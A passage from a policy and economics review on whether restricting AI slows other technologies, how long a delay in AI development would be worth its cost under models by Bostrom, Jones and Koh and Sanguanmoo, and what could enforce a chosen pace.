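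The review finds the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI weak in several places. Nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, but governments controlled early nuclear work. Software is harder to find than uranium, so compliance is harder to check. AI is also changing faster than international institutions usually can, and no event like Hiroshima has made countries agree about the danger. Most works that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, therefore stress its limits.

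Hatz still finds the comparison useful, though not as a model to copy. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which some researchers have adapted to a world where rival powers could sabotage each other's AI projects, and warnings such as the Baruch Plan's demand that the weaker side reveal its secrets first. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of uranium, although they rejected it. The warnings are probably the most valuable of these, because a bold proposal can be respectable and still be bad.

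Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. The superpowers could therefore scrap tens of thousands of warheads without feeling much weaker. No such point is yet visible for AI, and a government that expects each improvement to bring a further advantage has less reason to decide it has enough.

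## Whether restricting one technology slows the others

Even where a society can hold back one technology, believers in a single dial expect progress in other fields to slow too. They would have some evidence if attitudes to different technologies rose and fell together, if rules written for one technology obstructed others, or if politics split into a party for technology and a party against it. But attitudes and parties could line up this way even if a rule on AI did no harm to housing, energy or medicine. That harm, the spillover s in the inequality above, is much harder to observe.

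### What critics of AI think of other technologies

People who are optimistic about science in general tend to like AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best single predictor of a favourable answer overall, and among the best in every country. They also cite earlier work by Veckalov and colleagues, who found that broad differences in worldview shaped attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing alike. The 2026 paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but a pattern that appears in all 24 countries is unlikely to be due to chance.

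But the pattern leaves much unexplained. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their other values, the share who viewed AI favourably ranged only from 49% to 62%, so every group contained many supporters and many critics. The countries most favourable to AI were religious and traditional, and not especially optimistic about science.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found a modest link between faith in science and support for developing AI in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. They asked whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or replaces old problems with new ones. On seven-point scales, each step towards faith in science went with 0.22 of a step more support for developing AI, after controlling for party, education and several other factors. Two people at opposite ends of the science scale would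 therefore differ by about 1.3 points in their support for AI. Being a Republican or a Democrat made no clear difference. The survey's questions about caution and innovation mentioned AI, so they don't measure attitudes to technology in general.

Believers in the dial would also expect AI's critics to dislike other technologies. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American adults whether "the effects of the following technologies on society" had been positive or negative (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026).

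| Technology | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77% | 5% |
| The internet | 65% | 16% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 21% |
| Television | 56% | 15% |
| AI | 29% | 43% |
| Social media | 26% | 53% |

Only 5% thought that computers had done harm. Even if all of them thought the same of AI, they would make up about one in nine of AI's critics. The share who thought well of computers and the share who thought badly of AI add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of everyone who answered must have held both views. Alarm is also common among people who have worked in the technology industry. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 43% of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of the public.

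Europeans also distinguish between newer technologies, so their views probably don't just reflect distrust of whatever is less familiar than computers. According to Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*, 87% of EU citizens took a positive view of renewable energy and only 55% of AI, the lowest figure for any technology in the survey. So at least seven in ten of the people who weren't positive about AI must have been positive about renewable energy. The European Commission's pollsters interviewed 34,207 people in the EU and eight other countries in autumn 2024, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Breakthroughs in science & technology largely outweigh challenges, think most Europeans*.

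People can also want AI regulated without disliking it. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 Americans whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. By the summer, 68% of the 1,320 people in the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) said too little, including 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 63% of heavy users of AI.

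Regulating AI doesn't necessarily slow it, but *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey that asked directly about slowing and banning AI. Support for both was higher among people who saw more risk and among those who trusted the government more, while people who trusted AI companies were less keen on restrictions. This looks more like Roberts's dial for control than a dial for progress, since people who trust the government may be more willing to let it restrict all sorts of things.

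A direct test would involve asking the same people whether they wanted to slow AI and whether they wanted to slow gene therapy, nuclear power or driverless cars. These surveys do only part of this. They suggest that a general attitude to technology exists, but that it is weak enough that most of AI's critics don't view every technology the same way.

### Old rules and new machines

American environmental review is the usual example of a precautionary rule that went too far. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before approving or funding it, and opponents can sue over a study they consider inadequate. Scott Alexander, in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* (2024), reports hearing that bureaucracy delays the average large solar project by five to ten years, partly because a fossil-fuel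 company can use NEPA, a law meant to protect the environment, to delay a competitor.

But Congress wrote NEPA to cover almost anything a federal agency approves, so it was bound to affect some solar farms. The 1973 American ban on supersonic flight over land was a narrow rule, but a badly drafted one. People objected to booms that rattled their windows, but the ban limited speed rather than noise, so it also kept out later designs that would hardly have disturbed anyone. This was probably a serious loss to aviation, but it didn't hold back other industries.

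Some rules obstruct inventions that nobody had foreseen. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, gives the example of a rule requiring truck drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. He says that some unions want to keep the rule and that officials have yet to approve warning lights as a substitute. *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay on the blog From the New World, argues that older laws on energy permits, copyright and discrimination are now holding back AI.

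These spillovers are real, but they run from other fields into AI. They give reason to worry that a rule on AI might someday obstruct an invention nobody has thought of yet, and a broader rule is more likely to do so. To reduce this risk, Frazier proposes giving AI laws an expiry date or requiring regular reviews. His figures show that reviews can be a formality. Nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, but a later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or cut the text in 90% of reviews.

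### How incumbents stall progress

Carl Benedikt Frey's explanation of why progress stalls depends little on public attitudes to technology. He told the Chicago Booth podcast that a new technology needs many independent backers at first, because nobody knows which ideas will work. If the Red Army refused to fund a Soviet aircraft engineer, he had perhaps two or three other places to ask. When the American investor Bessemer turned down Google in 1999, Google could find money elsewhere.

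Large organisations become useful later, when somebody has to make the product cheaply, as Ford did with the Model T. But they then have sales to protect, which gives them reason to fear new products. Frey's example is Kodak. He thinks power has become too concentrated in both leading economies. China's central government has taken over industrial policy that provincial governors used to run, while American companies spend more on lobbying and sometimes buy promising rivals to shut them down.

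Frey doubts that anyone can control the pace of technology very well. He expects incumbents to capture barriers meant to slow it and keep them in place for a long time. By most estimates, he says, the EU's data protection law hurt small firms most, and AI regulation could do the same. This is a good argument against rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. But such rules would mainly harm AI, unless the protected companies used their power in other markets.

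Governments can also speed up technology by restraining companies. Luigi Zingales, one of the podcast's hosts, cited two examples from Frey's book: an antitrust settlement with AT&T spread the transistor to other firms, and antitrust pressure led IBM to stop bundling software with its machines. Frey wants some restrictions of this kind, so counting restrictions is not a reliable way to judge how fast technology moves.

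### Friends of progress who disagree about AI

If politics divided people into friends and enemies of technology, the strongest supporters of progress would all oppose restrictions on AI. At the first conference of the progress studies movement, in 2024, most of the people Alexander talked to were worried about AI safety. Most of them supported AI anyway, out of what he called "some generic loyalty to Progress", and he admitted to feeling a little of this himself. He may have unintentionally sought out people who were worried. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to observing the dial's effect, since these people seem to have let their view of technology in general override their view of AI.

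Other people want to restrict particular technologies without slowing the rest, which the dial is supposed to rule out. In her exchange with Crawford, Collier spoke for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money. She said that they worried mostly about advanced AI and gene synthesis, and that many of the remedies, such as better computer security and protective equipment, were themselves new technologies. Crawford agreed with Collier about a good deal, but he warned that effective altruists could become Luddites in effect, whatever they felt about technology.

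Frazier reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder that was also paying for research on AI safety, planned to spend more than $100 million over three years on economic growth and faster scientific progress. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy blamed the growth of regulation, even when well intended, for raising costs and slowing progress.

*The Enemies of Progress* rejects any exception for AI. The essay likens people who want to slow AI to the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s, and argues that progress has enemies who will never be persuaded, so its supporters must reduce those enemies' influence. A reader replied that the "dangerous fringe" the essay attacks includes some of AI's pioneers. The comparison also overstates the protesters' influence, since utilities cancelled many reactors because they no longer needed the electricity.

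Dean Ball is sceptical of early regulation for a different reason. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule may commit a society to the wrong course. A rule that hindered open-source models, for example, might leave a few enormous companies with too much power. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after more capable models had impressed him. He also worked in government on rules for companies that make DNA to order. Ball's objection applies even if a rule on AI has no effect on other fields, and better evidence can answer it.

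### The fight over state AI laws

The dispute over federal pre-emption, in which a national law would override state laws on AI, could show whether rules on AI stay narrow. Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty different sets of rules would stifle innovation. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, found overwhelming opposition to pre-emption in both parties in three polls of 1,000 to 2,000 voters in 2025.

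States have regulated many uses of AI, with laws covering algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and privacy. According to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), Texas requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and forbids developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. Public worry has therefore led to more than a narrow exception for extinction risks. Mowshowitz thought believers in the dial would predict that rules would fall on everyday uses, as these do. But legislators wrote these laws separately, in response to separate complaints about AI, rather than expanding one narrow rule to cover everything.

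Some of the rules have become weaker. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one based on notifying people, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC, a privacy group, complaining that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

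Drafting in Congress has been fairly precise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI but let them keep regulating how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the draft's main safety duties apply only to companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn over $500 million a year. These duties concern catastrophes, such as a model helping to carry out an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The freeze on state laws and the draft's provisions on audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year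 preemption of state laws* (2026).

A later bill from the same two members, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand as well. None of this was law by the end of that month. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states might now move faster than Congress.

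The fight did threaten one other technology, broadband. In December 2025 President Trump ordered that states with "onerous" AI laws should lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. But this link between AI laws and broadband funding existed only because opponents of the laws created it as a penalty.

### One mood or one cause

The best case for the dial comes from the United States around 1970. Within about five years the country gained NEPA, the supersonic ban and a new nuclear regulator, and economic progress appeared to slow. When Alexander asked at the conference what had happened in 1973, a speaker pointed to a loss of faith in technology among hippies and conservatives, which writers such as Rachel Carson and Ralph Nader had encouraged. Alexander later wondered whether high inflation had distorted some of the statistics, but noted that energy use, which inflation can't distort,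 shows a similar break.

If the speaker was right, a single change in mood tightened the rules in several fields at once, but that wouldn't mean that a rule in one field slowed another. If the government had never banned supersonic flight, the same anxious public would probably still have demanded environmental review. The surveys have a similar problem. The dial theory requires people's views of AI to shape their general optimism, but it is just as likely that their general optimism shapes their views of AI.

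A campaign against one technology may be more likely than a law to slow other technologies. Carson wrote about pesticides and Nader attacked unsafe cars, but both may have helped turn people against industry in general. Collier said of warning people about real risks that "it's hard to control the magnitude of the response". Most people would hardly notice a rule requiring a few large developers to have their models audited. But a movement that persuaded millions of people that engineers can't be trusted might well affect what they thought of a new reactor or vaccine.

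Data centres may already be an example. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* reports that cancellations of planned sites quadrupled in 2025 because of local resistance, and a growing number of states are considering a halt to new ones. Data centres also run ordinary computing for hospitals and banks, so blocking them could harm other fields. But neighbours complain about water, electricity bills and dirty air, and they might object just as strongly if the buildings had nothing to do with AI.

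A rule restricting AI could also slow other fields without changing anyone's attitude toward technology, because researchers in those fields use AI. How much it slowed them would depend on the rule. If a developer has to wait for an audit of its next model, a chemist can keep using existing models, but a law against using AI in laboratories would prevent that.

Comparing states could eventually provide a proper test. If AI laws hold back other technologies, states that pass them should later approve fewer homes, power lines and factories than similar states that don't. Texas's law took effect only in 2026, so it is too early to look for a difference. But the states that have regulated AI are not obviously hostile to building. Alexander heard that Texas had approved more solar power in recent years than all the other states combined, and Californian campaigners for more housing told him they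 had passed twelve bills in five years that legalized building over two million homes.

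## When a slower pace is worth what it costs

If a rule slowed AI and nothing else, the spillover term sV would drop out of the earlier inequality, leaving only the harm averted and the benefit forgone within AI. For a delay, let Δp be the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, L what the catastrophe would destroy, and C the benefit people forgo while they wait. The delay is worthwhile when

Δp × L > C

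Δp depends on what people do with the extra time. L and C depend largely on whose lives we count, and Nick Bostrom has written two papers based on very different answers to that question.

### People now alive and people yet to be born

Counting everyone who might ever live, Bostrom (2003) concludes in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The group of galaxies that includes our own has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades by which people can delay a technology would lose only a tiny fraction of all potential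 lives, while an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of them.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the risks and benefits only for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, an immediate launch lengthens the average life even if it has almost a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

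Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The table applies the inequality first to Bostrom's 2026 assumptions and then to a civilisation that could last a billion years.

| | Only people now alive | Future generations too |
|---|---|---|
| What a catastrophe destroys (L) | 1,400 years of life per person | 1 billion years of civilisation |
| Gain from waiting (Δp × L) | 70 years per person | 50 million years |
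| Cost of waiting (C) | about 254 years per person | 10 years |
| Better choice | Launch now | Wait |

The loss in the first column is large because, in Bostrom's model, 22% of people would die during the ten-year delay and miss the longer life. The delay would be a mistake even if it removed the danger completely, since launching at once has only a 20% chance of killing everyone.

But 22% is too high. In the model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, regardless of age, a rate chosen to produce an average of 40 more years of life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about six percentage points to be worthwhile, slightly more than the five in the example.

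Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he had already argued that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and so has a reason to want speed. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Most people presumably care about both existing and future people. The figures in the second column are so large that the interests of future people would determine the answer even if each counted for a thousandth as much as a living person. Some readers will take this as a reason to distrust this kind of calculation.

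### How long to wait

Choosing between now and ten years from now is artificial, because the launch could come at any time in between. In Bostrom's 2026 model, safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, people now alive gain from waiting as long as the chance of catastrophe is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

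The threshold is 18.6% with his death rates of 2.5% and 0.07% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105). If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to the threshold in eight months. Under the model, that is the best time to launch, with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for this case and many others.

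| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves almost nothing, there is usually little point in waiting for it, and if it goes very fast, it is soon finished.

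These times are sensitive to the assumptions. With the actual death rate of 0.8%, the threshold drops from 18.6% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before also favours waiting. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, this discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends heavily on a death rate that is about three times too high for the next few years.

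Someone who counts future generations can't wait forever either, because pandemics, wars and other technologies could also destroy civilisation. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AGI. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a good outcome by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower it. Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. If the AI risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time that risk is just under 1%. This is much longer than eight months but far shorter than 10 million years.

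### Growth against survival

Economists have approached the same question by asking how much danger a society should accept in order to become richer. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but also has a yearly chance δ of ending the world. Society should keep using AI as long as

v(c) < g / δ

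where v(c) is the value people put on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. Society should then use AI until people have become rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10.

How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

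| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of ending the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society should stop at once for all three values of γ. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The model's answer can fall from 40 years of AI to none when the risk doubles, so no one can use it to decide what to do. But it shows that people who agree about the danger may still disagree about the pace because they value extra wealth differently.

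When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Jones finds one large exception, which is that people can accept far more risk if AI also makes them live much longer, because the benefit and the harm are then both measured in years of life. This is how Bostrom arrives at 97%. His case for speed depends much more on medicine than on wealth, so evidence that AI was raising incomes without extending lives would greatly weaken it.

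The answer also varies from person to person. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. Bostrom adds that old or ill people have less time to wait. A single pace for everyone will be too slow for some and too fast for others, even if they all agree on the facts.

In Jones's simple model, nobody learns anything by waiting and AI never becomes safer, so the model can show how much total risk to accept but not whether a pause would help. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress, to try to answer that question. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that the corrected results supported pauses in some cases.

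Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue for speed because it may make humanity's long-run survival more likely. As Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but too poor to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value another car less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth would then raise the danger for a while but end the dangerous period sooner. In an example with invented figures, a 0.2% yearly risk of disaster adds up to 18% over a century. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3% but shortened the period to 50 years, the total risk would fall to 14%.

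This argument holds only if richer societies buy the protection in time. Jones had used similar reasoning in 2016 to conclude that a society may want to slow its growth as it gets richer, or redirect research towards saving lives. Whether speed helps also depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of keeping an AI model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to the next one. Going more slowly adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, because developers still take the same steps. A slowdown therefore makes things worse unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

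Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start would lower this to 40%. The pause itself adds less than two percentage points of danger, because the first models are relatively weak. To get down to 40%, a month of safety research has to remove about 8% of all later danger. If it removed about half as much, the same pause would leave the risk at about 57%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Δp, on which the whole inequality depends, is largely a guess.

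### A speed limit for a technology that people are still learning about

Delay can also be useful because it gives people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology while society is learning about its harms. According to Jones, they find that delay can be best when the benefits and harms are both large and the harms are partly irreversible. If people could undo all the damage from a technology, they would lose less by adopting it early and dropping it when something went wrong.

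People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A drug company discovers some side effects by treating more patients, and others only after years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

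In the model, a firm chooses the level of a technology at each date. The level might represent how widely people use the technology or how far engineers have developed it, and it can never fall. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a higher level increases the benefit or harm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and possibly much more. It is also more willing to take risks, because it takes a large share of the gains from success or bears only part of the harm from failure.

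The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mixture of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how it would develop the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that plan the ceiling for each date and revises the ceiling as evidence comes in. The firm can do as it likes below the ceiling but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it.

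The rule caps the level at each date, which makes it a little different from a speed limit on a road. It limits how much a firm already at the ceiling can grow before the next date, but a firm that has held back may jump straight to the current ceiling.

For example, suppose a company can introduce a technology at level 1, a small trial, or at level 10, nationwide use. In each of two years, each unit of the level gives society a benefit of 1 if the technology is good and a harm of 2 if it is bad. Both the company and the regulator think it has a 70% chance of being good, and a year of use at either level will show which it is.

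- If the company goes nationwide at once, society gains 20 if the technology is good and loses 40 if it is bad. The average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2.
- If it runs a trial and expands only if the trial goes well, society gains 1 + 10 = 11 or loses 2 + 2 = 4. The average is 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.5.

The regulator should therefore set a ceiling of 1 in the first year. In the second, it should raise the ceiling to 10 if the trial went well and otherwise keep it at 1. The company wouldn't choose this plan if it bore only a quarter of the harm, because it would expect a payoff of 11 from going nationwide at once and 7.4 from starting with a trial.

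The company may also know something the regulator doesn't. Suppose its own tests have already shown whether the technology is good. If the technology is bad, the company would lose money by introducing it at any level, so it won't.

| Average result for society | No limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows no more than the regulator | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| The company already knows the answer | 14.0 | 7.7 |

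Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to gamble (within the kinds of preference they allow). In the example, the worst case is 6.5, and no rule can guarantee more because the firm might have no extra information, in which case the regulator's own plan is the best available. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit never does worse than this. A firm stays below the limit only if it has a reason to be careful, and since it is keener to gamble than society is, its caution is good for society too.

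The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its plan. A regulator that promised to always hold the ceiling at 1 would want to break its promise after a successful trial. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, for instance by rewarding a firm for reaching the ceiling. But the regulator would later want to cancel the reward, because society benefits when a firm decides to stop early. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This is an advantage because future officials can change almost any rule made today.

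In the second row of the table, the limit that provides this guarantee leaves society 6.3 worse off, because a company that knows the technology is good still has to spend a year on the trial. Planning for the worst case makes sense if the worst case is terrible and the regulator can't tell how well informed the company is. If AI companies usually know what their models will do and act on that knowledge, society loses a lot from the limit.

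Irreversibility matters even more. If the company could withdraw the technology after a bad first year, going nationwide at once would be worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 to society. That is more than any plan that starts with a trial, so the regulator would set no limit. AI is partly reversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse extinction.

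The right ceiling also depends on how people learn. Suppose people would learn the answer just by waiting, perhaps because researchers could finish their tests without releasing anything. Waiting a year and then going nationwide if the results were good would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, slightly more than the trial, so the first ceiling should be zero. A trial also helps little if the danger appears only at level 10, as many people fear it will with AI.

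The model assumes that the regulator can observe the level of technology and enforce the ceiling. It includes only one firm, so no competitor can overtake a company that obeys. It also doesn't specify how high the ceiling should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on the largest AI experiments seemed premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. A regulator that agreed might set a ceiling that no company had yet reached, but it would have to keep checking, because the case for the limit depends on revising it. Bostrom comes to a similar view when he adds safety tests to his own model. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to choose a date in advance.

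Koh and Sanguanmoo say that both theorems still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, for instance because researchers develop safeguards, and if this is harder at higher levels. Waiting then gives people time to repair the technology as well as learn about it.

### When a delay makes things worse

A badly designed delay can raise the probability of catastrophe. The best-known reason is overhang, the unused capability that builds up during a pause. If developers stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the first training run after the pause can be far larger than the last one before it. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so a two-year pause would leave it with 16 times as much. The developer might then make four doublings' worth of progress in one jump, without the chance to learn from the models in between.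 Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and in an extreme version the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers.

One reply is that developers don't have to use all that computing power as soon as the pause ends. A regulator could raise the limit in steps, so that developers still built and studied the intermediate models. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts a year late with four times the computing power can follow exactly the same path of development while giving capabilities research 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. Most of the rest can go to safety research. This approach deals well with the overhang of chips if somebody can make developers keep to the slower path. It helps less with better algorithms, which can spread to anyone with enough computers. Overhang is therefore a strong argument against a pause that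 ends all at once, but much weaker against a gradual limit.

Another objection to slowing down is the AI companies' argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once general AI exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it in their work. He guesses that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow as the easier problems ran out. On this view, a pause before general AI exists would come when safety research is least productive. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop general AI quickly, sometimes faster than it otherwise would be, and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position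 abhorrent.

The windfall is plausible, and it is a good reason to save most of a delay for late in development. But developers would have to recognise the right moment and stop in time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI passes through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three-quarters of the danger. A company that meant to pause just before the dangerous stage but was three months late would miss most of the benefit. Rivalry would also be most intense by then. Researchers may learn less per month from an earlier slowdown, but it leaves more room for error, and they already have capable models to study.

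Delay also leaves other dangers in place for longer, which is partly why, in 2002, Bostrom wanted to hurry superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay will tend to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others together, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively small. In the calculation based on Binder's model, AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else has a 0.1% chance a year. If a year's safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk, it lowers that risk by two percentage points, while the year's delay adds about a tenth of a point from other dangers. Those dangers would have to be roughly 20 times larger to cancel the benefit. People can also work on vaccines and diplomacy without superintelligence, so a delay in AI needn't stop progress against the other dangers.

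A pause might also never end. Bostrom points out that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and their successors may do the same for the same reason. If future generations count, this is the most serious of the four objections, because never developing a technology that humanity needed could be an existential catastrophe. A pause that lowered the risk from AI by two percentage points but had a 3% chance of becoming permanent could then do more harm than good. An expiry date, one of Frazier's proposals for AI laws, would prevent a permanent pause, but the date might come before AI was safe. Stating in advance what evidence would end the pause avoids that problem, but officials could keep deciding that nobody had produced the evidence.

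## What could hold AI development to a chosen pace

A limit on the pace of AI development works only if someone can monitor that pace and make developers slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator who can do both. The National Institutes of Health came close with recombinant DNA research because most of the laboratories depended on public grants, but no government has comparable power over AI companies.

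### How AI differs from the technologies people gave up

Matthijs Maas, who collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, named several features that seem to have made restraint easier and that AI lacks or has only weakly. Some abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Some belonged to a single institution that could end the work by itself. Others disgusted or frightened the public.

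American engineers spent about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft without producing one, so President Kennedy could cancel it in 1961 without taking a product away from anyone. AI developers, by contrast, have something to sell at every stage. A chatbot that falls far short of human ability still earns money, which helps pay for the next model.

Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme with an announcement because his government owned it. AI has no single owner who could do the same, since several American companies and their Chinese rivals are developing it, and some of them give their models away.

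Public aversion has changed most since Maas wrote in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. More Americans now think AI has harmed society than think it has helped, and most want more regulation. But people who worry about AI often still use it, whereas hardly anyone had a use for human cloning.

Unlike most of the abandoned technologies, AI depends on equipment that very few factories can make. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips.

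### Where a government could take hold

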